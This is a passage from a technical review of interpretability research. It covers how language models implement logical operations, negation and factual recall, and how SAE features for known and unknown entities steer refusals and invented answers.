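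Shi and colleagues note that training is not guaranteed to find this construction. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with 1,000 neurons to output the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, with three inputs present at a time. The network learned a different solution, in which every neuron uses every input. Each weight takes one of two values, typically about 0.1 or −0.25 in relative terms, so there are four kinds of neuron for any pair of inputs. The table gives their outputs with a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs present.

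| Kind of neuron | a = 0, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: both weights positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Q: only a's positive | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| R: only b's positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| S: both negative | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(P − Q − R + S) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is a AND b, and other combinations of P, Q, R and S give the other operations. Other inputs add noise, but averaging over many neurons removes most of it. When ten or more inputs were present at once, the network began to use cruder solutions, such as outputting 0.4(a + b).

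A linear readout can recover all 4,950 ANDs from this network, but no single neuron represents a particular AND. Other training set-ups give sparser solutions. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), a network with 50 neurons was trained to compute 100 functions, each of a single input. When training penalised the fourth power of the error instead of the square, the network used a different small set of neurons for each function.

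### XORs that a model may never use

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable. A probe could therefore find logical features that no later part of the model uses.

XOR is the usual test case. A linear probe that can read two binary features, a and b, can detect AND by checking whether a + b is above 1.5, and OR by checking whether it is above 0.5. But no threshold on a weighted sum of a and b separates the two cases where XOR is true from the two where it is false. If all four cases are equally common, such a probe can reach at most 75% accuracy, for example by detecting OR instead. Higher accuracy means that the model has combined a and b nonlinearly.

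In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Sam Marks (2024) tested this on LLaMA-2-13B with statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela". Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". One property Marks probed for, which has no obvious use, was whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not". Linear probes on a middle layer detected this property, and every other XOR that Marks tried, with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

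If this is common, it is a problem for probing. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for truth only on statements about geography. "True" and "true XOR not about geography" have the same labels in this data. If the model's activations contain both, the probe may learn a mixture of the two and fail on other subjects. In practice, probes often carry over to new subjects, at least partly, possibly because the XOR signals are weak. In the activations Marks studied, the presence of "not" lined up with the direction of greatest variation and the presence of "Alice" with the third greatest, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

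A weak signal can be enough for a probe. One reply to the post suggested that a model computes a slightly differently when b is present, for instance because the same attention heads fetch both and have to divide their attention. Suppose that this adds a small third term to the activation:

h = a d₁ + b d₂ + 0.1 (a AND b) d₃

If the three directions have length 1 and are at right angles, then

a XOR b = h·d₁ + h·d₂ − 20 h·d₃

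The probe recovers the XOR exactly from an interaction one tenth as strong as the features, as long as the noise along d₃ is small.

Hänni and colleagues suggest that their result on random weights could explain what Marks found. But when Marks shuffled LLaMA's weights, the probe for "Alice" XOR "not" no longer did better than 75%, so randomness alone does not seem to explain the finding. Another reply pointed out that XORs with "not" may be useful after all, because the truth of "Oslo is not in Venezuela" is the XOR of whether Oslo is in Venezuela and whether the sentence contains "not".

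Other people's tests gave weaker results. One commenter prefixed Amazon reviews with "Alice" or "Bob" and probed a different model for the XOR of the name and the review's sentiment. Accuracy was above 90% for each property but at most 75% for the XOR. In the small model Pythia-70m, another commenter exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer and at one point in training. Marks's dataset was small, with 3,000 statements for activations of 5,120 entries, and some probes on it scored below 50%. This problem disappeared when Marks reran the experiment with 10,000 different inputs. So XORs of unrelated properties are readable in some models but not others. None of these tests intervened on the XOR directions, so they do not show whether any model uses them.

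### Implication and other rules

Several studies have used interventions to locate where trained models carry out logical inference. In *A Implies B*, Hong and colleagues (2024) gave three models problems such as this: P or Q implies R, S implies T, P is true, Q is false, and S is true; is R true? Solved examples in the prompt led the models to write a short proof before answering, beginning with the fact that settles the question, here P. Mistral-7B wrote correct proofs about 70% of the time and Gemma-2-9B about 83%. Gemma-2-27B reached 86% on a harder set that also included rules with "and".

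To find which parts of the model were responsible, the researchers changed the question from R to T, so that the proof should begin with S instead of P, and patched activations between the two prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, this revealed four families of attention heads that work in sequence. The percentages are for one typical head in each family and exclude attention to the solved examples.

| Family | Where the head mainly attends | What it contributes |
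|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | The conclusion of the relevant rule (over 85%) | Finds the rule that the question is about |
| Rule-moving | The variable in the question (about 50%) | Copies the rule's information to where the answer begins |
| Fact-processing | The sentence with the relevant fact (about 60%) | Looks up the fact |
| Decision | The correct first word of the proof (about 80%) | Selects that word |

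The MLP layers had little effect, apart from the first. This is surprising if logic gates are made of MLP neurons, but the test would miss some gates. Changing the question reveals only components whose output depends on the question, so a neuron that combined P and Q the same way in both prompts would not show up. However, Hong and colleagues found that most of the circuit becomes active only after the model has processed the question, which makes it less likely that the model combines P and Q beforehand.

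Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B have the same four families of heads. Gemma-2-27B also has heads for the logical operator, which seem to be absent or unimportant in Gemma-2-9B. Three-layer transformers trained only on this task solved it almost perfectly, but their components were less clearly specialised.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a wider range of logic. Their dataset, PropLogic-MI, covers 11 rules, including De Morgan's laws, which relate AND and OR through negation. A typical prompt gives the truth values of A and B, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for C. If A is true and B is false, C is true. The paired prompt makes B true, so C becomes false. Two-hop problems add an intermediate variable that the model must work out first. The dataset has 20,000 pairs that give the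 facts before the expression and 20,000 that give the expression first. Slightly over half of each set are two-hop problems. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

They first replaced the attention and MLP outputs for one part of the prompt with an average, layer by layer. This did the most damage in early layers for the facts, in middle layers for the expression, and in late layers for the question. The order was the same when the expression came first, so it does not simply follow the order of the text. Part of it is unavoidable, though, because the model produces its answer at the last token of the question, and later layers have fewer chances to move information there from other positions.

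Patching individual tokens showed that most of the effect came from tokens at the end of a unit of text, namely the truth value that ends a fact, the last token of the expression and the last token of the question. Operators such as "or" had almost no effect at their own positions. The model seems to gather information about a whole clause at the clause's final token. In the middle layers, the effect of the truth values declined while the effect of tokens that refer to the variables rose. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a lookup, in which attention heads copy each truth value to its variable. In harder problems, the fact tokens still had an effect in late layers.

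The analysis covers only pairs for which the model answered both prompts correctly. When the facts came first, these made up about 75% of the pairs for Qwen3-8B and 77% for Qwen3-14B, but only 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral. A model that guessed at random would get both right 25% of the time, so many of the Llama and Mistral pairs in the analysis may be lucky guesses. The analysis also doesn't examine how the models fail.

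Hong and colleagues located attention heads, and Chen and colleagues located layers, token positions and heads, but neither study identifies sparse features. These experiments can't show whether a head that copies information from the word "True" carries a feature for truth, for the word itself, or for the value of one particular variable.

### How models process "not"

Feature-level evidence is better for negation, an operation that even recent models often get wrong. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added a negation such as "not" or "never" to questions that eight models had answered correctly. The models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. The six open models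 repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it originally.

A model could complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" in two ways. It could promote animals in general and then suppress the amphibians, or it could construct a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes answers such as "mammal". *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) reports both mechanisms in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with construction the more prominent. Attention first moves information about "not" to the word it negates, and attention in the middle layers then carries a combined representation to the end of the prompt. For more than 80% of the examples, the logit lens showed that the outputs of these middle layers' attention promoted words related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". The paper also identifies SAE features in the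 MLP outputs that amplify this representation.

Other heads interfere in late layers by promoting words like "frog" only because they are associated with "amphibian". Zhou and colleagues restricted attention in late layers to the first token and the current one, so that it could no longer fetch information from other tokens. With the restriction starting at the best layer for each model, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 45% to 66% in Mistral and from 51% to 68% in Llama. These models had therefore processed the negation at least partly correctly in some of the cases they originally got wrong.

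Yoon and colleagues found that suppression was more important. In Gemma 3 12B, adding "not" shifts the residual stream at the end of the prompt in a similar direction whatever the question. The shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with their mean. Subtracting the mean shift restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. In later layers, the shift weakens the heads that retrieve "Madrid", strengthens heads that gather information about the type of answer, and activates MLP neurons that promote a stock alternative such as "Paris". The top 1% of neurons in these layers (3,533 neurons) accounted for 40% of the total estimated positive effect.

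The two accounts may differ because they are based on different questions. "Not gas" leaves little besides solids and liquids, so one representation can stand for it. But "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities, so a model that only suppresses "Madrid" needs another way to choose one.

### A single feature for negation

Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, looked for individual SAE features that control negation when a model translates. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in negation, such as "He is happy with the price" and "He is not happy with the price". They found candidate features by contrastive selection, then steered the model with the top ones during translation. For each of three models, they kept one feature that was good at adding and removing negation in English, and tested it on new sentences in English, French,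 Vietnamese and Chinese. An attempt counted as a success only if the translation was in the right language, had the opposite polarity and otherwise kept its content.

| Model | Where the feature fires | Success adding negation | Success removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Negation words | 91–97% | 91–96% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Negation words and the words they apply to | 93–99% | 94–98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Words in negated contexts | 72–90% | 57–92% |

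The ranges span results in the four languages. The same features succeeded at least 77% of the time in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which the researchers had not used to choose them. They also worked on 216 longer sentences from a translation benchmark, although adding negation was less reliable in Llama, where it succeeded 63% of the time in Chinese.

These features detect more than the English word "not", since they respond to negation in languages that mark it differently. But all the sentences used to find them contained an explicit negation word, so it is unclear whether they also respond to "fail", "lack" or "unwilling". One test suggests that negation without such a word may use similar directions. In 44 cases, a model had translated a Chinese negation with an antonym or a prefix, such as "unwilling". Subtracting the average difference between negated and affirmative activations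 reversed the meaning in 68% of them. However, the test used the whole difference rather than an SAE feature.

The evidence that the model uses the negation feature is also incomplete, because the steering vectors were two to six times as long as the average difference between negated and affirmative activations. Removing negation this way subtracts a fixed amount at every token of the sentence, whether or not the feature is active there, so it is not an ablation. Translation also only requires the model to preserve a negation, not to draw any conclusion from it.

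### Features that match a rule but have no effect

Nguyen and colleagues kept features that had already changed the output, but features that researchers choose because they match a rule may have no effect on it. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained two-layer transformers on three artificial languages (matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English sentences). The rules of these languages are fully known, so it is clear what a feature for one of the rules should do, although the rules are not logical operations. The transformers followed the rules in more than 99% of the strings they produced.

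SAEs trained on the first layer's output learned features that matched the grammar well. In the bracket language, some features tracked how many brackets were open or which ones belonged together. In the English one, each part of speech had a feature. The arithmetic language puts each operator before the expressions it applies to, so the model has to track how many expressions are still missing. One feature fired exactly when one expression was missing.

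If the model used this feature to decide when to stop, forcing it to its highest value should make the model write one more expression and stop, and setting it to zero should make the model misjudge the end. Menon and colleagues tried both settings, as well as the negative of the highest value. They report four unfinished strings that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model wrote exactly the number needed under every setting. Changing the adjective feature also had no visible effect on how many adjectives the model wrote or on whether its sentences were grammatical.

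The model may store the same count elsewhere in the activation, so the experiment shows only that this feature does not control it. The SAEs were also very sensitive to their setup. In the arithmetic language, replacing the activations with TopK reconstructions left 99.9% of the model's output valid when the SAE did not normalise its data, but none when it normalised both inputs and reconstructions. SAEs with an L1 penalty consistently failed to find interpretable features. Menon and colleagues propose adding a term to the SAE's training loss that rewards features for affecting the output. In preliminary tests, this often produced features that were both interpretable and causal.

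### A layer with explicit logic

Another option is to build logical operations into the model. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) replaces some MLP neurons with units that compute AND and AND-NOT. Each unit first computes two numbers between 0 and 1 from the layer's input x:

A = sigmoid(w_A · x)

B = sigmoid(w_B · x)

It then outputs A × B for "A and B" and A × (1 − B) for "A and not B". If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, the outputs are 0.18 and 0.72. This is fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

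The fuzzy units did help with a purely logical task, N-bit parity. The parity of N inputs is their XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. With 75% accuracy counted as solved, single-layer networks solved parity for up to 8 inputs using fuzzy units and up to 6 using ordinary neurons. With four layers, the figures were 8 and 7.

Fuzzy units did not help a language model with 125 million parameters. Training failed when a layer consisted only of fuzzy units, so three quarters of each layer's parameters went to ordinary neurons. The resulting model predicted text about as well as a standard model of the same size, but after two passes through the data it scored 79.0% on a grammar test, compared with the standard model's 82.3%. It was weaker on quantifiers, such as "some" and "every". It was also weaker on words such as "any" that usually need a negation or question nearby, even though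 it had units for negation.

Oskin reports that units in the first layer perform real two-input logic, while deeper units mostly depend little on B, which stays near 0.5. The published averages are weak evidence for this. The average of A × B falls from 0.134 in the first layer to between 0.013 and 0.040 in the others, but A falls by a similar factor, and the average of A × B is about half that of A in every layer. B could also average 0.5 by varying between 0 and 1. Even when a unit does compute "A and not B", the formula doesn't show what A and B stand for. Most of them are mixtures of several properties, and only a few units had a readable meaning.

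In a second version, Oskin added units modelled on quantifiers. One type keeps a running maximum of a value between 0 and 1 over the tokens so far, as a soft form of "there is at least one". The other keeps a running average, as a soft form of "most". Each unit has a learned decay rate that starts at zero. Adding these units removed the grammar deficit after the first pass through the data and halved it after the second. But after training, the units kept information for only a few tokens, with a median half-life of about 1.5 tokens. The readable ones, a few percent of the network, detected recent grammatical cues. Some fired on a comparative such as "larger" and helped to predict "than", and others fired on a passive verb and helped to predict "by".

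## Factual recall

The prompts for the logic problems above contained the facts the model needed. In factual recall, the prompt gives only a subject and a relation, as in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the model has to supply the attribute, "basketball", from what it learned in training.

### The path from subject to answer

Meng and colleagues (2022) studied this process in GPT models with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's embeddings, so that the model could no longer tell what the subject was. In the noisy run, they restored one activation at a time to its original value:

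indirect effect = P(answer) with noise and one activation restored − P(answer) with noise

For example, if noise lowers the probability of "basketball" from 0.9 to 0.1, and restoring one activation raises it to 0.5, the indirect effect of that activation is 0.4. MLP outputs in the middle layers had large indirect effects at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs look up facts about the subject, and changed individual facts in the model's recall by editing an MLP's weights.

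Geva and colleagues (2023) described the process in three stages. In the early and middle layers, MLPs enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many of the subject's attributes. Information about the relation moves to the prompt's last token. Attention heads then extract the relevant attribute from the enriched vector and copy it to the prompt's last token, where the model produces its answer. When the subject comes first, the enrichment cannot be limited to the relevant attribute, because "Jordan" cannot attend to the later tokens that specify the relation.

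"Jordan" alone could refer to a country, so a model also needs the first name to identify Michael Jordan. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) uses this token to explain how an MLP can both combine features and recall a fact. Suppose an attention head has copied information about "Michael" to the "Jordan" position. An AND neuron can then detect the full name, using its input vector to combine the two names. If its output vector is the direction for basketball, the neuron also supplies the fact. This example is idealised, and a real model may spread the computation over many neurons.

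Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found a similar path in Gemma 2 2B and 9B (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They patched activations from prompts about entities the model knew into prompts about entities it didn't know. Early attention heads merged the parts of a name into its last token, and later heads moved attributes from there to the end of the prompt. The pattern was the same across entity types.

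### Later changes to this account

Newer studies have found that the answer comes from more than one path. According to the review of earlier work in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), several mechanisms contribute to recall and their effects add up. An invented example for "The Colosseum is in the country of" shows how this can work. The numbers are contributions to each word's logit.

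| Source of the contribution | Italy | Rome | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that extract facts about the Colosseum | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Heads that respond to the word "country" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The two groups of heads single out Italy only when their outputs are added together, so no one component links the Colosseum to Italy.

The same review describes evidence that researchers can isolate information about the relation at the last token and transplant it into another prompt. A small set of attention heads seems to carry this information there. The paper's own experiments suggest that models represent some relations more neatly than others. The range of answers a relation allows predicted how well probes performed and how concentrated the relation's features were in individual heads.

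The role of the MLPs also depends on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared the effects of blocking attention and MLP outputs in several models. In models based on Qwen, recall depended mainly on early attention layers. Editing facts by changing MLP weights could therefore target the wrong part of these models. The paper tests two possible reasons, how the models split names into tokens and other design differences, but the cause remains unclear.

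*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to models that generate text by filling in masked positions. Restoring ten neighbouring layers at once had large effects at the subject's tokens in layers 0 to 8 and 18 to 25. The paper attributes the later peak to layers passing the information on rather than to a second lookup.

Within the early block, no single MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03. Restoring the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 together gave 0.78, restoring attention in layer 0 gave 0.24, and restoring both gave 0.94. Testing one layer at a time would have missed most of the MLPs' combined effect. The paper interprets the result as a sign that the MLPs' lookup depends on what the first attention layer writes at the subject, although restoring the MLPs alone produced most of the effect.

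### Features for known and unknown entities

A model may represent whether it has a fact to recall. Ferrando and colleagues looked for SAE features that represent this. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 models for attributes of each one. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. Some labels may be wrong, because a model can guess an attribute correctly or fail on the few attributes tested.

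They then selected features by contrast, using activations at the last token of each name:

score = share of known entities on which the feature fires − share of unknown entities on which it fires

To find features that detect unknown entities, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They scored each feature on each of the four entity types and ranked features by their lowest score. A feature that scored 0.9 for players, films and songs but 0.1 for cities would rank below one that scored 0.5 on all four. They excluded features that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers, and scores levelled off from about layer 9 in Gemma 2 2B.

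The top "known entity" feature fired on names such as "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine". The top "unknown entity" feature fired on "Turquoise Submarine", the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The researchers also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features fired more often on these titles and the "known" features less often.

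These tests show that the features work across several types of entity, but they don't establish exactly what the features detect. Models tend to recall facts about entities whose names were common in their training data, so a feature that detects familiar names would pass most of the same tests as one that detects whether the model can recall facts about the entity.

#### Steering refusals and inventions

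Gemma 2 has a base model, which only continues text, and a chat model, which Google also trained to decline some questions it can't answer. Ferrando and colleagues used the features they had found in the base model to steer the chat model. They added a feature's direction at the last token of the entity and at the tokens that end the user's instruction, then counted how many of 100 questions about unknown entities the model refused to answer.

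When steered with the "unknown entity" feature, Gemma 2 2B refused almost every question, whatever the type of entity, including one about a famous basketball player. When steered with the "known entity" feature, it refused slightly less often than usual. For example, it normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when steered this way. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

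The steering vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector itself, so they may have pushed the model into states that it never reaches in ordinary use. The researchers compared them with ten random features at the same strength, which helps to rule out general damage as the explanation. A more direct test of use removed the "unknown entity" direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

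W′ = W − (the part of W that writes along d)

After this change, no component could write along direction d, and the model refused far fewer questions. The edit adds nothing to the activations, so the result is better evidence that the chat model relies on d when it refuses.

The SAEs were trained on the base model, but their features also affect the chat model. This suggests that chat training reused a distinction between known and unknown entities that the base model had already learned. The base model may use the same distinction in recall. Attention heads that extract attributes paid less attention to unknown entities than to known ones. Steering with the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to a known entity, while steering with the "known" feature increased it. So the "unknown" feature can interfere with the step that moves an attribute from the subject to the end of the prompt.

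Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew an entity. Steering with the "unknown" feature lowered the logit of "Yes" relative to "No" for known entities. Steering with the "known" feature slightly raised it for unknown entities, but the model already leaned towards "Yes" for these without steering.

A model can recognise an entity and still give a wrong answer about it. To find features that predict such errors, the researchers compared activations just before correct and incorrect answers, excluding refusals. The best feature in an older model, Gemma 2B, distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.73. On ordinary text, it fired on passages about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The feature therefore responds to more than the model's own uncertainty, and with such a modest AUC, it misses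 many errors.

### The known-answer circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study how features like these lead to a refusal in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder that has 30 million of them.

Haiku completed the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Batkin is not a known athlete, but the name of a sport is a likely continuation. When the researchers asked Haiku, as an assistant, which sport Batkin plays, it replied with an apology that it could not find a record of such a sports figure.

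In the graph for the apology, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Two kinds of feature activated this group. One fired on almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, so refusal seems to be the default. The other fired on unfamiliar names.

For the same question about Michael Jordan, features related to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. The table shows how such a circuit can work, using invented numbers and applying a ReLU to each total.

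| Person in the question | Conversation | Unfamiliar name | Known answer | "Can't answer" activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Michael Jordan | 2 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| A name the model knows less well | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

In the last row, the "known answer" features are only half as active as they are for Jordan, yet they still suppress the refusal completely. They could suppress it even if the model recognised the name but did not know the answer.

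Lindsey and colleagues found a case that fits this explanation. They asked Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku refused.

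They also asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of their co-authors. Haiku declined, and none of the "known answer" features was active. Activating them suppressed the "can't answer" features and made Haiku invent an answer. When a name is familiar, the model can usually recall an answer too, but in the Karpathy case it recognised the name without being able to recall the answer. The label "known answer" is therefore too strong for these features, since they can fire when the model recognises only the name.

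Tests on the original prompts mostly agreed with the graphs. Activating the "known answer" features for Batkin made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". However, activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

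Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal to show how far an intervention can support a claim. If changing an activation produces more refusals, the change has this effect under the tested conditions, but the researcher has not necessarily found the refusal mechanism. An intervention on one prompt can show what would have changed that answer without showing that the same change would work on other prompts. The Karpathy experiment provides this single-prompt evidence. It explains one false answer, and Lindsey and colleagues do not estimate how many other false answers have the same cause.

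### Separating a city's country from its continent

The enriched vector for a city should contain many facts about it. If SAE features each represent one attribute, a researcher should be able to change the country the model recalls for a city without changing the continent. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) tested this with data from RAVEL, a benchmark for separating related facts.

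The researchers used 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small predicted correctly when the prompt contained five solved examples. For each pair of cities, they copied selected features from one city's token to the other's. If the selected features represent the country, copying them from Tokyo to Toronto should change the model's output for Toronto's country to Japan but leave its output for the continent as North America. They trained a mask to select the features for each attribute. The final score averages two accuracies, one for changing the target attribute and one for preserving the other.

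The paper compared four SAEs with two alternatives. The simpler one, which it calls neurons, used the individual entries of the residual stream. The other, distributed alignment search (DAS), is a supervised method that rotates the residual stream to find directions for the attributes.

A two-dimensional example shows why rotation can help. Suppose that a city's vector is

h = c × (0.6, 0.8) + k × (0.8, −0.6)

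where c stands for its country and k for its continent. City A has c = 1 and k = 1, which gives h = (1.4, 0.2). City B has c = 2 and k = 3, which gives h = (3.6, −0.2). Copying the first entry from B to A gives (3.6, 0.2), for which c = 2.32 and k = 2.76, so both attributes change. Copying only the amount along (0.6, 0.8) gives (2, 1), for which c = 2 and k = 1. Only the country changes.

| Features | Score at layer 1 | Score at layer 5 |
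|---|---|---|
| Entries of the residual stream | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 64 |
| Apollo SAE, trained to preserve the model's output | 54 | 44 |
| Apollo SAE, trained to preserve later layers as well | 59 | 44 |
| DAS | 94 | 94 |

These scores are for changing the country, and those for changing the continent were within five points. Only the OpenAI SAE, which used TopK, did about as well as the entries of the residual stream. This is a low standard, because those entries have no special meaning.

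Even a score of about 70 may reflect little separation. At layer 1, the mask for changing the country copied 89% of the residual stream's entries. It changed the country correctly in 96% of cases but preserved the continent in only 46%. Copying the entire vector would also change the country, and would preserve the continent whenever both cities were on the same one. If 40% of the pairs shared a continent, copying the entire vector would score (100 + 40) / 2 = 70.

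The high DAS score suggests that the two attributes have separate directions, which the SAEs failed to isolate. But the training and test data contained different pairings of the same 40 cities, and GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. DAS may therefore have learned some directions that work only for these cities.

Some SAEs also damaged the model's knowledge before the researchers changed any features. At layer 1, replacing the activation with the OpenAI SAE's reconstruction left 95% of the model's answers intact, while one of the Apollo SAEs left almost none. The study covers a small model and early SAEs, so it doesn't show how well newer SAEs separate attributes. Matryoshka SAEs did this well in the later SAEBench comparison.

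### Groups of features for entities and relations

A model may also use more than one feature to represent a fact's subject or relation. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of SAE features that activate together in Gemma 2 2B.

For each prompt, they took the five most active features at every token and layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9. After removing features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary tokens, they treated each remaining connected set as a group. They then ablated the groups one at a time and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Usually only two or three groups had a large effect.

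The prompts covered the capital, currency and language of ten countries, translations of eleven words into three languages, and five ways of changing eight verbs, such as putting them in the past tense. The model answered all of them correctly without interventions.

When asked for China's capital, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Ablating the "China" group pushed "Beijing" out of the top five answers, which were now other capitals such as Madrid and Warsaw. Ablating the "capital" group instead made "the" the most likely next word, followed by "China" and "Beijing". The first ablation removed the country but kept the request for a capital, while the second mostly removed the request but kept the country.

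The researchers steered answers by ablating one group of features from the prompt and amplifying another. For a question about China's currency, they replaced the "China" and "currency" groups with "Nigeria" and "language", and the model answered "English", Nigeria's official language, with 96% probability. They tested all such changes on prompts worded differently from those used to find the groups.

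| Task | Changing the entity or word | Changing the relation | Changing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For country facts, using only the most influential feature from each group lowered these success rates to 83%, 83% and 75%, so one feature was often enough. Attempts to change the relation to synonym, antonym or past tense almost never succeeded. The researchers suggest that attention heads may handle such relations, which depend more on context or apply to every verb.

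Eight of the ten country groups began in the first layer, while most relation groups were in the last quarter to half of the model. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model represents concrete entities earlier than abstract relations. The late relation groups could also represent the type of answer the model is about to give, like the "say a capital" neurons in the Dallas question.

The groups' labels are less certain than their effects. In the groups from prompts about Spain, no feature's automatic description mentioned Spain, and some features for the word "beautiful" had descriptions about Scotland. The researchers therefore chose groups partly by whether ablating them changed the answer predictably, which favours groups that will later steer well. In two of the tasks, they also combined several groups. Features that fire only on the word "China" will also correlate almost perfectly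 within a short prompt, so the method can't distinguish features for the country from features for its name.

To test specificity, Deng and colleagues ablated a group and measured accuracy on other questions. Removing groups for country facts left accuracy at 100% on other country questions and on verbs, and at 93% on translation. Removing verb groups lowered accuracy to 73% on country facts and 64% on translation, so those groups were less specific. The results also depend on the dictionary, since steering succeeded only about 27% of the time when they repeated the translation task with transcoders.

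### Facts spread over many neurons

If several features represent a country, the facts about it may be spread over even more neurons. According to Shone and Dunlap, this was one of three reasons for studying learned features instead of neurons. The other two were that neurons fire on unrelated inputs and that representations seem to change from layer to layer. Their study re-examines all three by using the J-lens to measure what neurons add to the residual stream.

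The first finding, that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once, can hold even if the neuron fires on several kinds of text. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects have only the name in common. An automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention "John".

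This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it subtracts its output vector. A researcher who looked only at the words the vector itself promotes would miss what the neuron does.

To test whether representations change between layers, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This makes it easier to study facts whose parts come from many layers, because an output vector for "John" in one layer can keep nearly the same label in another.

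The third finding is that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that "John" has a logit 4 points above the next answer, and that ten neurons each add 0.6 to that logit. Removing one neuron leaves a lead of 3.4, so the answer stays the same. Removing seven takes away 4.2 points, and the answer changes. A researcher can still describe what each neuron contributes, even though no single one is necessary.

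Spread-out information can be harder to interpret than this. In Newgas's network for computing ANDs, for example, no single neuron represented a particular AND. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that factual recall in Llama is closer to the "John" example, with several paths that each have an interpretable effect.

This redundancy also makes it harder to show that a model has lost a fact. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A wrong answer after such training is therefore weak evidence that the fact is gone.

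A neuron's readable output does not fully explain recall. The "John" neuron adds the same name for a question about a computer program and a question about the author of a Gospel, so its output vector contains neither fact. The link between the question and the name must lie in what makes the neuron fire, which depends on its gate and up vectors and on everything earlier layers have written to the stream.

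## Chains of intermediate steps

A model that answers the Dallas question without writing out its reasoning may or may not have identified Texas before producing "Austin". To find out, researchers look for a representation of Texas in the model and test whether changing it changes the answer.

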